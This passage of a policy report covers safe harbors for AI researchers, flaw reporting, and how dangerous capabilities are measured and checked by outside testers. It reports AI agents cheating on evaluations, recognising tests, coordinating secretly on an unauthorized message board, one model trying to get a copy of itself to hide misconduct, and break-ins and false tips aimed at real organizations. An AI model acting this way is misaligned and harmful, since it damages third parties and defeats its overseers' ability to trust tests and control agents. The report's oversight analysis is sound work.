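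### A legal and a technical safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments for AI companies. One is a legal safe harbor, in which a company promises not to sue or threaten researchers who act in good faith and follow its vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets the rules for testing its systems and reporting flaws. The company agrees to treat their work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, to make no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and to waive any terms of service that would forbid the research. If someone else sues a researcher, the company will make it known that the work was done in good faith.

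A company could keep that promise and still close the researcher's account, so the proposal adds a technical safe harbor. The company would promise to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It would also promise to offer appeals, to restore accounts it suspended by mistake, and not to restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests.

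In return, researchers test only the systems the policy covers, report flaws promptly, and avoid disrupting services or using other people's data. They keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Both commitments depend on who decides what counts as good faith. In early 2024 Meta and Anthropic left that decision to their "final and sole discretion", so either company could have withdrawn protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it. Removing that discretion is the most important condition of the proposed legal safe harbor. Researchers would have to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary.

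Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to handle researchers' accounts. A company could let universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance. Each organization would have its own credentials for the company's service and would answer for any misuse of them. Meta has used a similar arrangement for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as intermediary. Alternatively, the company could approve researchers itself but publish its criteria, give reasons for its decisions and allow appeals, ideally with independent review.

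Under the proposal, the company still decides whether to make the commitments, writes the testing rules and chooses the partner organizations. The paper itself warns that the company could pick only a few partners or leave out its critics. The company also does not have to give anyone an unreleased model, so the proposal would not have let outsiders test the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

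A company also can't promise that prosecutors won't bring charges. Longpre and colleagues suggest that governments may have to write protection from criminal liability into law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) supports protection from lawsuits and suspensions but opposes blanket immunity. Researchers would have to show that they had met stated conditions, and someone could check this after a dispute arose.

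### What companies have adopted

After reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI became the first company to extend its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the proposal described the scope as still unclear. Other companies' safe harbors at the time mainly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorized account access, and excluded jailbreaks.

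In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs vulnerability-reporting programmes for other companies, published standard terms for AI research. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) reports that an organization adopting them agrees not to take legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. The standard terms cover only AI systems that the organization owns or controls. If a test of one company's agent led it into another company's website, the second company would not be bound by the first company's commitments. The announcement did not name any developer that had adopted the terms.

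Developers have also used bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, to test model behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to give a wide range of forbidden answers. OpenAI offered the same amount for one that got a model to answer ten questions on biological and chemical safety. Both companies selected the participants, and OpenAI made its participants sign non-disclosure agreements. Google's 2025 bounty for AI products covered flaws such as the theft of a user's data, but not jailbreaks. Such programmes can help a company fix its safeguards, but they don't protect a researcher who works without an invitation or wants to publish.

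### Coordinated flaw reporting

A researcher who finds a jailbreak may need to tell several companies, since a prompt that works on one model often works on others. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a shared reporting system that Longpre and a larger group proposed that year. The system would have a standard report form with rules for good-faith testing, the same legal and technical protections as the earlier proposal, and a Disclosure Coordination Center to track known flaws and what developers did about them. Before this proposal, researchers tended to email a flaw to one developer and hear nothing more, or post it on social media.

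A working version of the reporting form followed in July 2026. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that they asked for different information and classified harms in incompatible ways. Reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more. The paper's tool, FLARE-AI, has six required questions and up to 30 in all, and prepares a single report for every affected developer, security agency and incident database.

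The tool is still a demonstration, and only a few organizations have agreed to receive reports directly. Anthropic and Google advised on its design, but that does not commit them to act on the reports. A common form makes it easier to report flaws to developers, but developers still decide whether to fix them.

Shared reporting also has a dual-use problem, because a list of working jailbreaks would be useful to attackers. A software maker can often fix a flaw within the usual 90 days of confidentiality, but a jailbreak may take longer if the developer has to retrain the model. Several developers may also fix the same jailbreak at different speeds. A coordination centre could publish that a flaw exists and how each company has responded, while withholding the prompt until all of them are ready.

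### Depths of access

How much researchers can establish about a model's risks depends on their level of access. Permission to test the public version leaves some questions unanswered.

| Access | What a researcher can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether a customer can get past the safeguards | What the model could do if it didn't refuse |
| Safeguards removed | What the model could do for someone who stole it or disabled its filters | Whether the tests brought out its full ability, and how well the public product blocks misuse |
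| Visible reasoning, the working text that some models produce before an answer | Signs that a model recognized a test or planned to deceive | Whether the text reflects what actually produced the answer |
| Internal weights | How easily retraining removes safeguards or brings out hidden abilities, and what happens inside the model | How the filters and monitoring around the finished product perform |

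Suppose a researcher asks a public chatbot for help with a virus and it refuses. The model may lack the knowledge, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the question. Longpre and colleagues note that outsiders often can't tell which part of a closed system intervened. The difference matters because a separate filter would not restrict someone who stole the model's weights.

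Researchers also need a model version that stays the same. If a developer updates a model halfway through a study, nobody can repeat the earlier tests. Access to weights solves this for open models. For closed models, a developer could keep an old version available to researchers or let them study it on its premises without letting the weights leave.

None of these kinds of access includes a company's internal records, which an investigator of a breach like the one at Hugging Face would also need.

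### The EU's rule for vetted researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act shows what a legal right of access might look like. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers access to data, but it does not give researchers permission to attack their systems.

A researcher applies to a national regulator. The researcher must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, be able to protect the data, and promise to publish the results for free. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or the measures platforms take against them. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data, but it has 15 days to ask for a change to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously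 endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides.

This takes the final decision away from the company, which a voluntary safe harbor can't do. But the detailed rules for vetted access to non-public data have applied only since 29 October 2025. Most earlier evidence concerns a separate duty in Article 40 to let researchers use public data. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. In December, it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the act, including obstructing researchers. X's terms of service had prohibited eligible researchers from independently collecting public data that the law entitled them to. A right of access therefore needs a regulator willing to enforce it, and enforcement can take years.

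For AI models, the closest European equivalent is in the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including visible reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to take legal action over good-faith testing that meets the code's conditions. Developers still choose among the applicants, but they must publish their criteria.

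Copying Article 40 for AI would cause two problems. Many people who find security flaws are freelancers or hobbyists, and a rule requiring an academic or non-profit affiliation would exclude them. A mistake could also have worse consequences, because a leak of a frontier model's weights could permanently give attackers a powerful tool, whereas a leak of platform data can expose users' private lives.

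### Impostors, leaks and poor reports

A criminal could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that their legal safe harbor depends on how people behave, so it doesn't cover anyone who breaks the law or the testing rules. This is a good answer on lawsuits, because most criminals already ignore the terms of service.

The case for protecting researchers from account suspensions is weaker, because suspensions can stop an attacker in the middle of an attack. If a company waited before closing a suspicious account, an impostor might obtain instructions for making a pathogen, and the company couldn't take them back even if the user were later found to have acted in bad faith. Restoring an account after a mistaken suspension would usually be enough for research on bias or copyright, but for biological weapons and advanced hacking, it is safer to approve researchers before they get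 access, even though this slows their work.

The danger of leaks also depends on the depth of access. Someone testing a public chatbot could leak only the flaws they find. Someone with access to an unrestricted model could misuse it or have their account stolen, and someone with a copy of the weights could leak the whole model. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own computers and logging each session. But logs also let the company see what its critics are investigating, so a researcher might reasonably want an outside body to hold the logs.

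A flood of poor reports is a realistic concern, because AI has made it easy to write a convincing account of a flaw that doesn't exist. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after receiving many worthless reports of this kind. A safe harbor gives people less reason than a bounty to send such reports, because it pays nothing. It also need not oblige a company to investigate every report. A form with fields for the model version and the steps to reproduce a flaw, as in software security reports, would help staff dismiss the weakest submissions quickly.

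Vetting also takes staff. Longpre and colleagues describe company access programmes that had few people to handle applications, and some applicants never got a reply. A law that only prohibited retaliation for good-faith tests of public models would require no vetting, so most of the vetting work would come from requests for deeper access. Universities could do some of it, but under the 2024 proposal they would be responsible for any misuse by the people they approved. They might therefore refuse to vouch for research on the most dangerous abilities, where outside checks would be most valuable.

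## How dual-use risk is measured, and what outsiders add

Any law on frontier models depends on measuring what a model can do. Developers do most of the measuring themselves, and they sometimes reach conclusions that slow their own work. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the highest cyber level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had already delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. But OpenAI had written the framework, chosen the tests and judged the results. Outside testers can check some of those choices, although their own results are often less certain than a single percentage suggests.

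### From a feared misuse to a threshold

An assessment starts with a description of the feared misuse, including who would attempt it and how much skill and money they would have. The developer then sets a capability threshold. OpenAI has two for cybersecurity. A model reaches the High level if it removes obstacles that now limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. For the Critical level, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

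- without human help, the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them;
- given only a high-level goal, the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and a hardened system is one with extra defences.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known kinds of weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than past disasters. Tests of whether a model can coach a beginner through routine laboratory work matter most for CB-1, while tests of whether it can predict the effect of a new mutation matter most for CB-2.

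Words such as "many", "significant" and "hardened" leave a lot to judgement, so two honest assessors could disagree about whether the same results put a model over the threshold.

### Building tasks and drawing out ability

Testers cannot safely let a model attack a power grid or make a pathogen, so they build substitute tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four that the company uses to look for Critical ability in biology. In each, the model must predict the results of laboratory experiments.

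| What the model has to predict | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered virus shells will package properly | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well three bat coronaviruses enter cells through receptors from 35 mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as viruses that infect bacteria evolve in the laboratory | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

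Astra missed all four thresholds, and on the first task it did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is some evidence that Astra lacks Critical ability in biology. But OpenAI acknowledges that it had difficulty setting the last three thresholds, which it chose after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It also notes that the coronavirus experiment is less relevant to a threat than the design problem it stands in for, because the researchers introduced no new mutations. A model might fail at these predictions and still help a weapons maker in some other way.

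Testers also have to draw out a model's full ability. Besides using a version without safeguards, they give the model software tools and let it use a large number of tokens, the small pieces of text it reads and writes. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its cyber tests and found that the strongest models' performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker willing to pay for more tokens could get further than the tests showed.

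The next step is to test the safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59% for Sol. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 60% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and this figure leaves out the filters and account monitoring that OpenAI adds. Because attackers can retry, the company also runs a stricter test, which the model passes only if it resists every attempt in a series.

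Finally, the assessor compares the model with what an attacker already has, such as search engines, textbooks and other models. This baseline keeps rising. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well on AISI's narrower cyber tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had in February. A closed model that offered only the same help would therefore add little risk by June, even if it had added a lot in February.

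### A simulated attack on a company network

The best-known outside test of cyber ability is AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

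In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished six of ten attempts, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished three. The newer Mythos also finished a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

It is tempting to conclude that the newer Mythos was twice as good as GPT-5.5, but ten attempts can't establish this. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For small samples, statisticians often use the Wilson interval. If a model succeeds in a proportion *p* of *n* attempts, and *z* is 1.96, the interval is:

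(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The formula gives a range of about 11% to 60% for three successes in ten (0.356 ± 0.248) and about 31% to 83% for six in ten (0.572 ± 0.260), so the two ranges overlap heavily. If the models were equally good, a gap of three or more successes would arise by chance about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each model.

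Other evidence favours the newer Mythos. It finished the second simulation, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found it much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, although an earlier version had been very close. The ranking is probably right, but the ten attempts alone don't prove it.

For a decision about safeguards, the ranking may not matter much, because three successes are enough to show that a model can complete the attack. An attacker who made five independent attempts at a 30% success rate would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Even at 11%, the bottom of the interval, the chance would be 44%. A short series of failures, however, is weak evidence that a model is safe, because a model that failed all ten attempts could still have a success rate as high as 28%.

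### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026) ran into a different problem in June, when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without safeguards, and to the model's unedited reasoning.

Sol often exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden shortcuts. METR calls this cheating, and detected it more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted attempts that involved cheating.

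| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not stated; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of these ways of scoring cheating is satisfactory. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the longest tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, although an ability to get around the rules of a test is itself worrying.

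METR, the outside tester, did not consider any of the estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. Because its own measurement had failed, it based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by Sol's developer, OpenAI.

If a disclosure law required a developer to publish only a time horizon, the developer could choose between 11.3 hours and more than 270 hours. A useful report would also have to state which version the developer tested, how many attempts it made, what token limit it set and how it counted cheating.

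AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found similar behaviour in models from several developers. Every model it checked had sometimes broken the rules of AISI's cyber tests without being prompted to. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives rates from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs, with a Wilson interval of about 11% to 18%). The true rates may be higher, because AISI's automated monitor can miss cases.

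Models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Because asking was unreliable, staff at AISI read the records of its published tests by hand. They know of no case in which undetected cheating inflated the results. Reading the records takes time, and a 30-day limit on government review would leave little to spare.

### Tests on the live internet

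Outside testing can also cause harm. In AISI's July 2026 tests, models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says that the institute ran the exercise 122 times across seven models, and that the actions occurred in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

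The actions occurred in nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5 and one of 35 for Sol, but these proportions shouldn't be read as failure rates. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. The runs therefore lacked the independence that a Wilson interval requires.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

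AISI blamed its own set-up for part of this. The models had open internet access and no cyber filters, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. Mistakes in some instructions also led agents to conclude that they could not solve the task within its limits. Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" given the open access and missing filters. The set-up did make trouble much more likely, but it doesn't explain everything, because some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions to solve the task properly.

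A law that sends powerful models to outside testers would therefore need to set security standards for the testers too. AISI has since added tighter network controls and is introducing live monitoring.

The clearest disagreement between a developer's tests and an outsider's came in September and concerned Astra. OpenAI had built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach, to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without production safeguards, Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that when OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, there were 34 serious warnings about Astra's behaviour and 73 about Sol's.

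On 28 September, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people's systems depend on. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

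Both sets of results could be correct. A model may behave better on everyday coding and on the kind of failure its developer has just studied, but worse in a situation the developer didn't emphasize. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Someone who relied only on OpenAI's two tests would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

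### A laboratory trial with novices

AISI reports that, on written biology tests, models now outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. But an attacker would also have to carry out the laboratory work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of how much models help with that work.

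The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI models. The other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, and had to choose their own methods and materials.

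The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The results suggested a smaller benefit. In the group with models, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. They struggled most with assembling DNA, where the models often gave them incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

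Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

This trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into capable virologists within eight weeks. But only nine people completed the core tasks, so it doesn't rule out that the models gave some dangerous help. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

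The trial also can't show how much risk later models pose, since they may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published almost a year after the trial ended, treats all three models in that family as High capability in biology and chemistry. The trial did not include trained biologists, the group that matters most for a threshold like CB-2. They could spot a model's errors and might gain more from its correct answers.

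SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra more recently, and OpenAI published the results in its system card. Astra achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded on a test of practical virology knowledge, but did slightly worse than Sol on two other tests. It also gave the first answer to earn full marks on a test of evading biosecurity screening, though SecureBio's experts doubted whether the answer was efficient and reliable enough to work in practice. Without another laboratory trial, nobody can say how much these abilities would help a real person.

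### Stale tests

Critics argue, with plenty of evidence, that tests go out of date too quickly to support legal duties. The newer Mythos solved the six longest tasks in AISI's narrower cyber suite on every attempt, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The longest would take an expert about 12 hours, so the suite can't measure the model's ability beyond that. Epoch AI notes that several tests on which models had scored near the maximum also failed to show the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

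The pace of progress is uncertain. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend.

Old tests can also overstate a model's ability. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model may have learned about some of those flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported, which it is unlikely to have recalled from training.

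These examples are a better argument for updating tests regularly than for abandoning them. A statute that named a particular benchmark would soon be obsolete, but one that required current tests and let a regulator revise the details could keep up. The regulator would also have to decide when a changed model needs a new test, because the jump from three finishes to six came from a newer version of a model with the same name.

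### Models that recognize a test

A model that can tell it is being tested might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide an ability. METR saw substantial test awareness in Sol. In an AISI experiment in April, an agent in an isolated test system worked out the institute's name despite attempts to conceal it. After the July incident, AISI still couldn't say when its agents had understood that they were dealing with real people.

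Reassuring test results are less reliable than alarming ones. A model that produces a working exploit for a new flaw must be able to write one, but a failure might reflect inability, poor effort or concealment. The exception is cheating, which can create a false success, though testers can often catch it by reading the records.

METR found Sol's open misconduct somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, and would presumably notice worse. If later models misbehaved much less, they might be better aligned with their developers' intentions or just better at avoiding detection. Reading a model's reasoning helps to distinguish the two, but OpenAI found Astra's reasoning a less reliable guide than Sol's. METR says an ordinary test before release can't establish which is true, and that testers would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

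### Undefended networks

AISI's simulated network had no staff looking for intruders and lacked many common security tools. Models started with access to the network and were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claims only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to their network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

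OpenAI's tests of Astra came closer to the real world. Its experts had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. But the products ran on test computers, without a company security team that could respond. According to Plushcap's summary of an article by Socket, independent evaluators found that Astra could not compromise fully hardened targets in certain tests. If so, some outsiders saw less ability than OpenAI's Critical label might suggest, so outside testing doesn't always make a model look more dangerous.

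Evidence now comes from a real breach as well as simulations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company with real defences. One breach can't provide a success rate, but it shows that these abilities extend beyond the laboratory. AISI is now building simulations with active defences, which should make its results more informative.

### What outsiders have added

Outside testers reported several findings in 2026 that the developers had not. METR published its three estimates for Sol on 26 June, about two weeks before OpenAI published the model's system card, and made clear that the usual measure no longer worked. AISI used one definition of cheating to compare models from rival companies, which no single developer was well placed to do. AISI first saw a model try to manipulate real people in its July tests. Its September simulations revealed a weakness in Astra that OpenAI's test based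 on the Hugging Face breach had not shown.

But the outsiders were not fully independent. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had to leave both out of part of its study of cheating.

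Developers can also see things that outsiders can't. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR could not have found these incidents by testing the released model. A developer's assessment is therefore necessary, but it isn't enough on its own, particularly when the developer concludes that a model is safe.

### Evidence that would settle the question

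It would help most if a developer and an outside body separately tested the same version of a model, after agreeing on the thresholds, the token limits and how to treat cheating. They would need at least about 40 attempts at each important task, and would publish both sets of results whatever the outcome. The case for making outside tests compulsory would be much stronger if outsiders regularly found dangerous abilities that developers had missed, and weaker if the two sets of results usually agreed. The government's cyber benchmark can't provide this comparison publicly because it is classified.

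The most useful tests for cyberattacks would run on networks with active defenders and count how often a model succeeded before they stopped it. For biology, researchers would need to repeat the trial by Hong and colleagues with current models and far more people, including some with laboratory training. Such trials take months and would be expensive, so no developer could run one before every release. A regulator could instead commission one every year or two to check whether the quicker written tests still predict what people can do in a laboratory.

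## What voluntary cooperation has delivered

Tests before release estimate what a model might do. In 2026 governments and businesses also needed to know what models had already done to their systems, and in the United States they depended mostly on developers to tell them. Supporters of voluntary cooperation expect developers to report promptly and fully in order to keep the trust of officials and customers. The year's incidents provide a rough test of that expectation.

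| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected party knew | When the public learned, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test | January | August | Before Anthropic published | By 9 September, from Anthropic |
| Three other Anthropic models broke into three organizations during tests | From April | 24 July | Anthropic sent notices on 27 July and reached two of the three | 30 July, from Anthropic |
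| An Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | By 9 October | By 9 October, from the New York Times and the State Department |
| Incident at the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September, 84 days later | Unclear |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, without OpenAI's help | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI, which disclosed its role |
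| An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October, from the police and Anthropic |

### Slow discovery

In the cases with reliable dates, most of the delay came before the developer knew anything had happened. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false murder tip and another nine to tell the police, according to the dates in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police department called the delay "unacceptable", although its spam filter had caught the tip before any investigator saw it.

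Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the three break-ins to April, so the company took at least 85 days to notice it. Anthropic started looking on 23 July and found all three within a day. It notified the organizations three days later and published its account three days after that. Neither of the two organizations it managed to reach had detected the intrusion, so they might never have found out without Anthropic's notice.

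State reporting deadlines start only when an incident is discovered, so even if a 72-hour deadline had covered the false tip, it would have shortened Philadelphia's 81-day wait by about six days. A duty to monitor tests while they run could have shortened it far more. Anthropic itself concluded that real-time monitoring and a proper check of the test computers' internet connections would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

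Developers were not always the first to report an incident. GovAI notes that the public has also learned of incidents from independent researchers, breached companies and government testers. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026). Google confirmed an incident only after a press report. The research group Transluce recorded a crude, failed attack on the US Education Department's website by agents apparently linked to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. OpenAI itself had disclosed that its agents interacted in unintended ways with the Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites.

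The table makes Anthropic look worse than its rivals, but Anthropic also searched its records very widely, published what it found, and urged other developers to do the same. A company that has not searched its records could have had just as many incidents without any becoming public. Nobody can calculate what share of incidents developers report, because the total is unknown.

OpenAI's disclosure of what happened at Hugging Face led to a disclosure by Anthropic. It prompted Anthropic to begin its review, in which Anthropic found break-ins that had gone unnoticed for months. This is good evidence that incident reports help other companies, and it supports publishing them whether or not the law requires it.

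Anthropic's review also shows how hard such incidents are to find. Only six of the 141,006 test runs it covered involved the three break-ins. An outside auditor choosing runs at random would have to read about 55,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six. An annual audit would therefore need good automated searches, and the auditor would need to check that the developer had kept all the records.

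### Corrections to Anthropic's first account

An investigation by METR improved the public record before METR had reported anything. Anthropic had missed the January break-in in its own review because the AI agent it used to search for relevant records overlooked a set of tests with internet access. Staff found the missing records in August while gathering material for METR, as Anthropic (2026) explains in a later assessment of the four incidents.

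Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and the company used its own model, Claude, to review those. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. The visa applications and the false tip, which Anthropic considers much less severe, came to light a few weeks later.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation after further experiments made it less convincing. The company had told its models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake left the connection open. In July it therefore described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently mistaken real companies for part of the exercise. In the later experiments, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 at different points in its attack and changed the evidence it was given.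 Clearer signs that the targets were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task and that its behaviour was reckless.

In a simulation of the same situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. Its decision to publish all this suggests that it cared about more than its reputation. But for several weeks officials and customers had only the more flattering explanation, and nobody outside the company had the evidence to challenge it.

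Some voluntary accounts also leave things out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a safeguard failure that Anthropic itself reported. In its report, the company redacted another incident, although Claude had judged that Anthropic could publish it in some form. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have demanded an outside audit but had not.

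Anthropic had also changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The old threshold covered a model that could "significantly help" an attacker, while the new one covers a model that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said that its models might give significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The change may be justified, but a reader told only that the models are below the threshold would not know it had changed. A law could require companies to report results against both the old and new wording for a year after any such change.

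### The METR and Redwood inquiries

OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) relayed it, was fairly short. OpenAI said an agent in a test used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. Over five days it broke into several outside computers and then Hugging Face, apparently looking for the test's answers.

On 26 August OpenAI published a fuller report, alongside reports from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR also concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring program worked rather than at stealing the answers.

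These findings changed what a developer should do to prevent another attack. Hiding the answers more securely would not have addressed the main cause, and monitoring each agent separately could have missed the coordination between them. OpenAI let outsiders make these findings within about five weeks of its first disclosure, though no court order or statute required it to.

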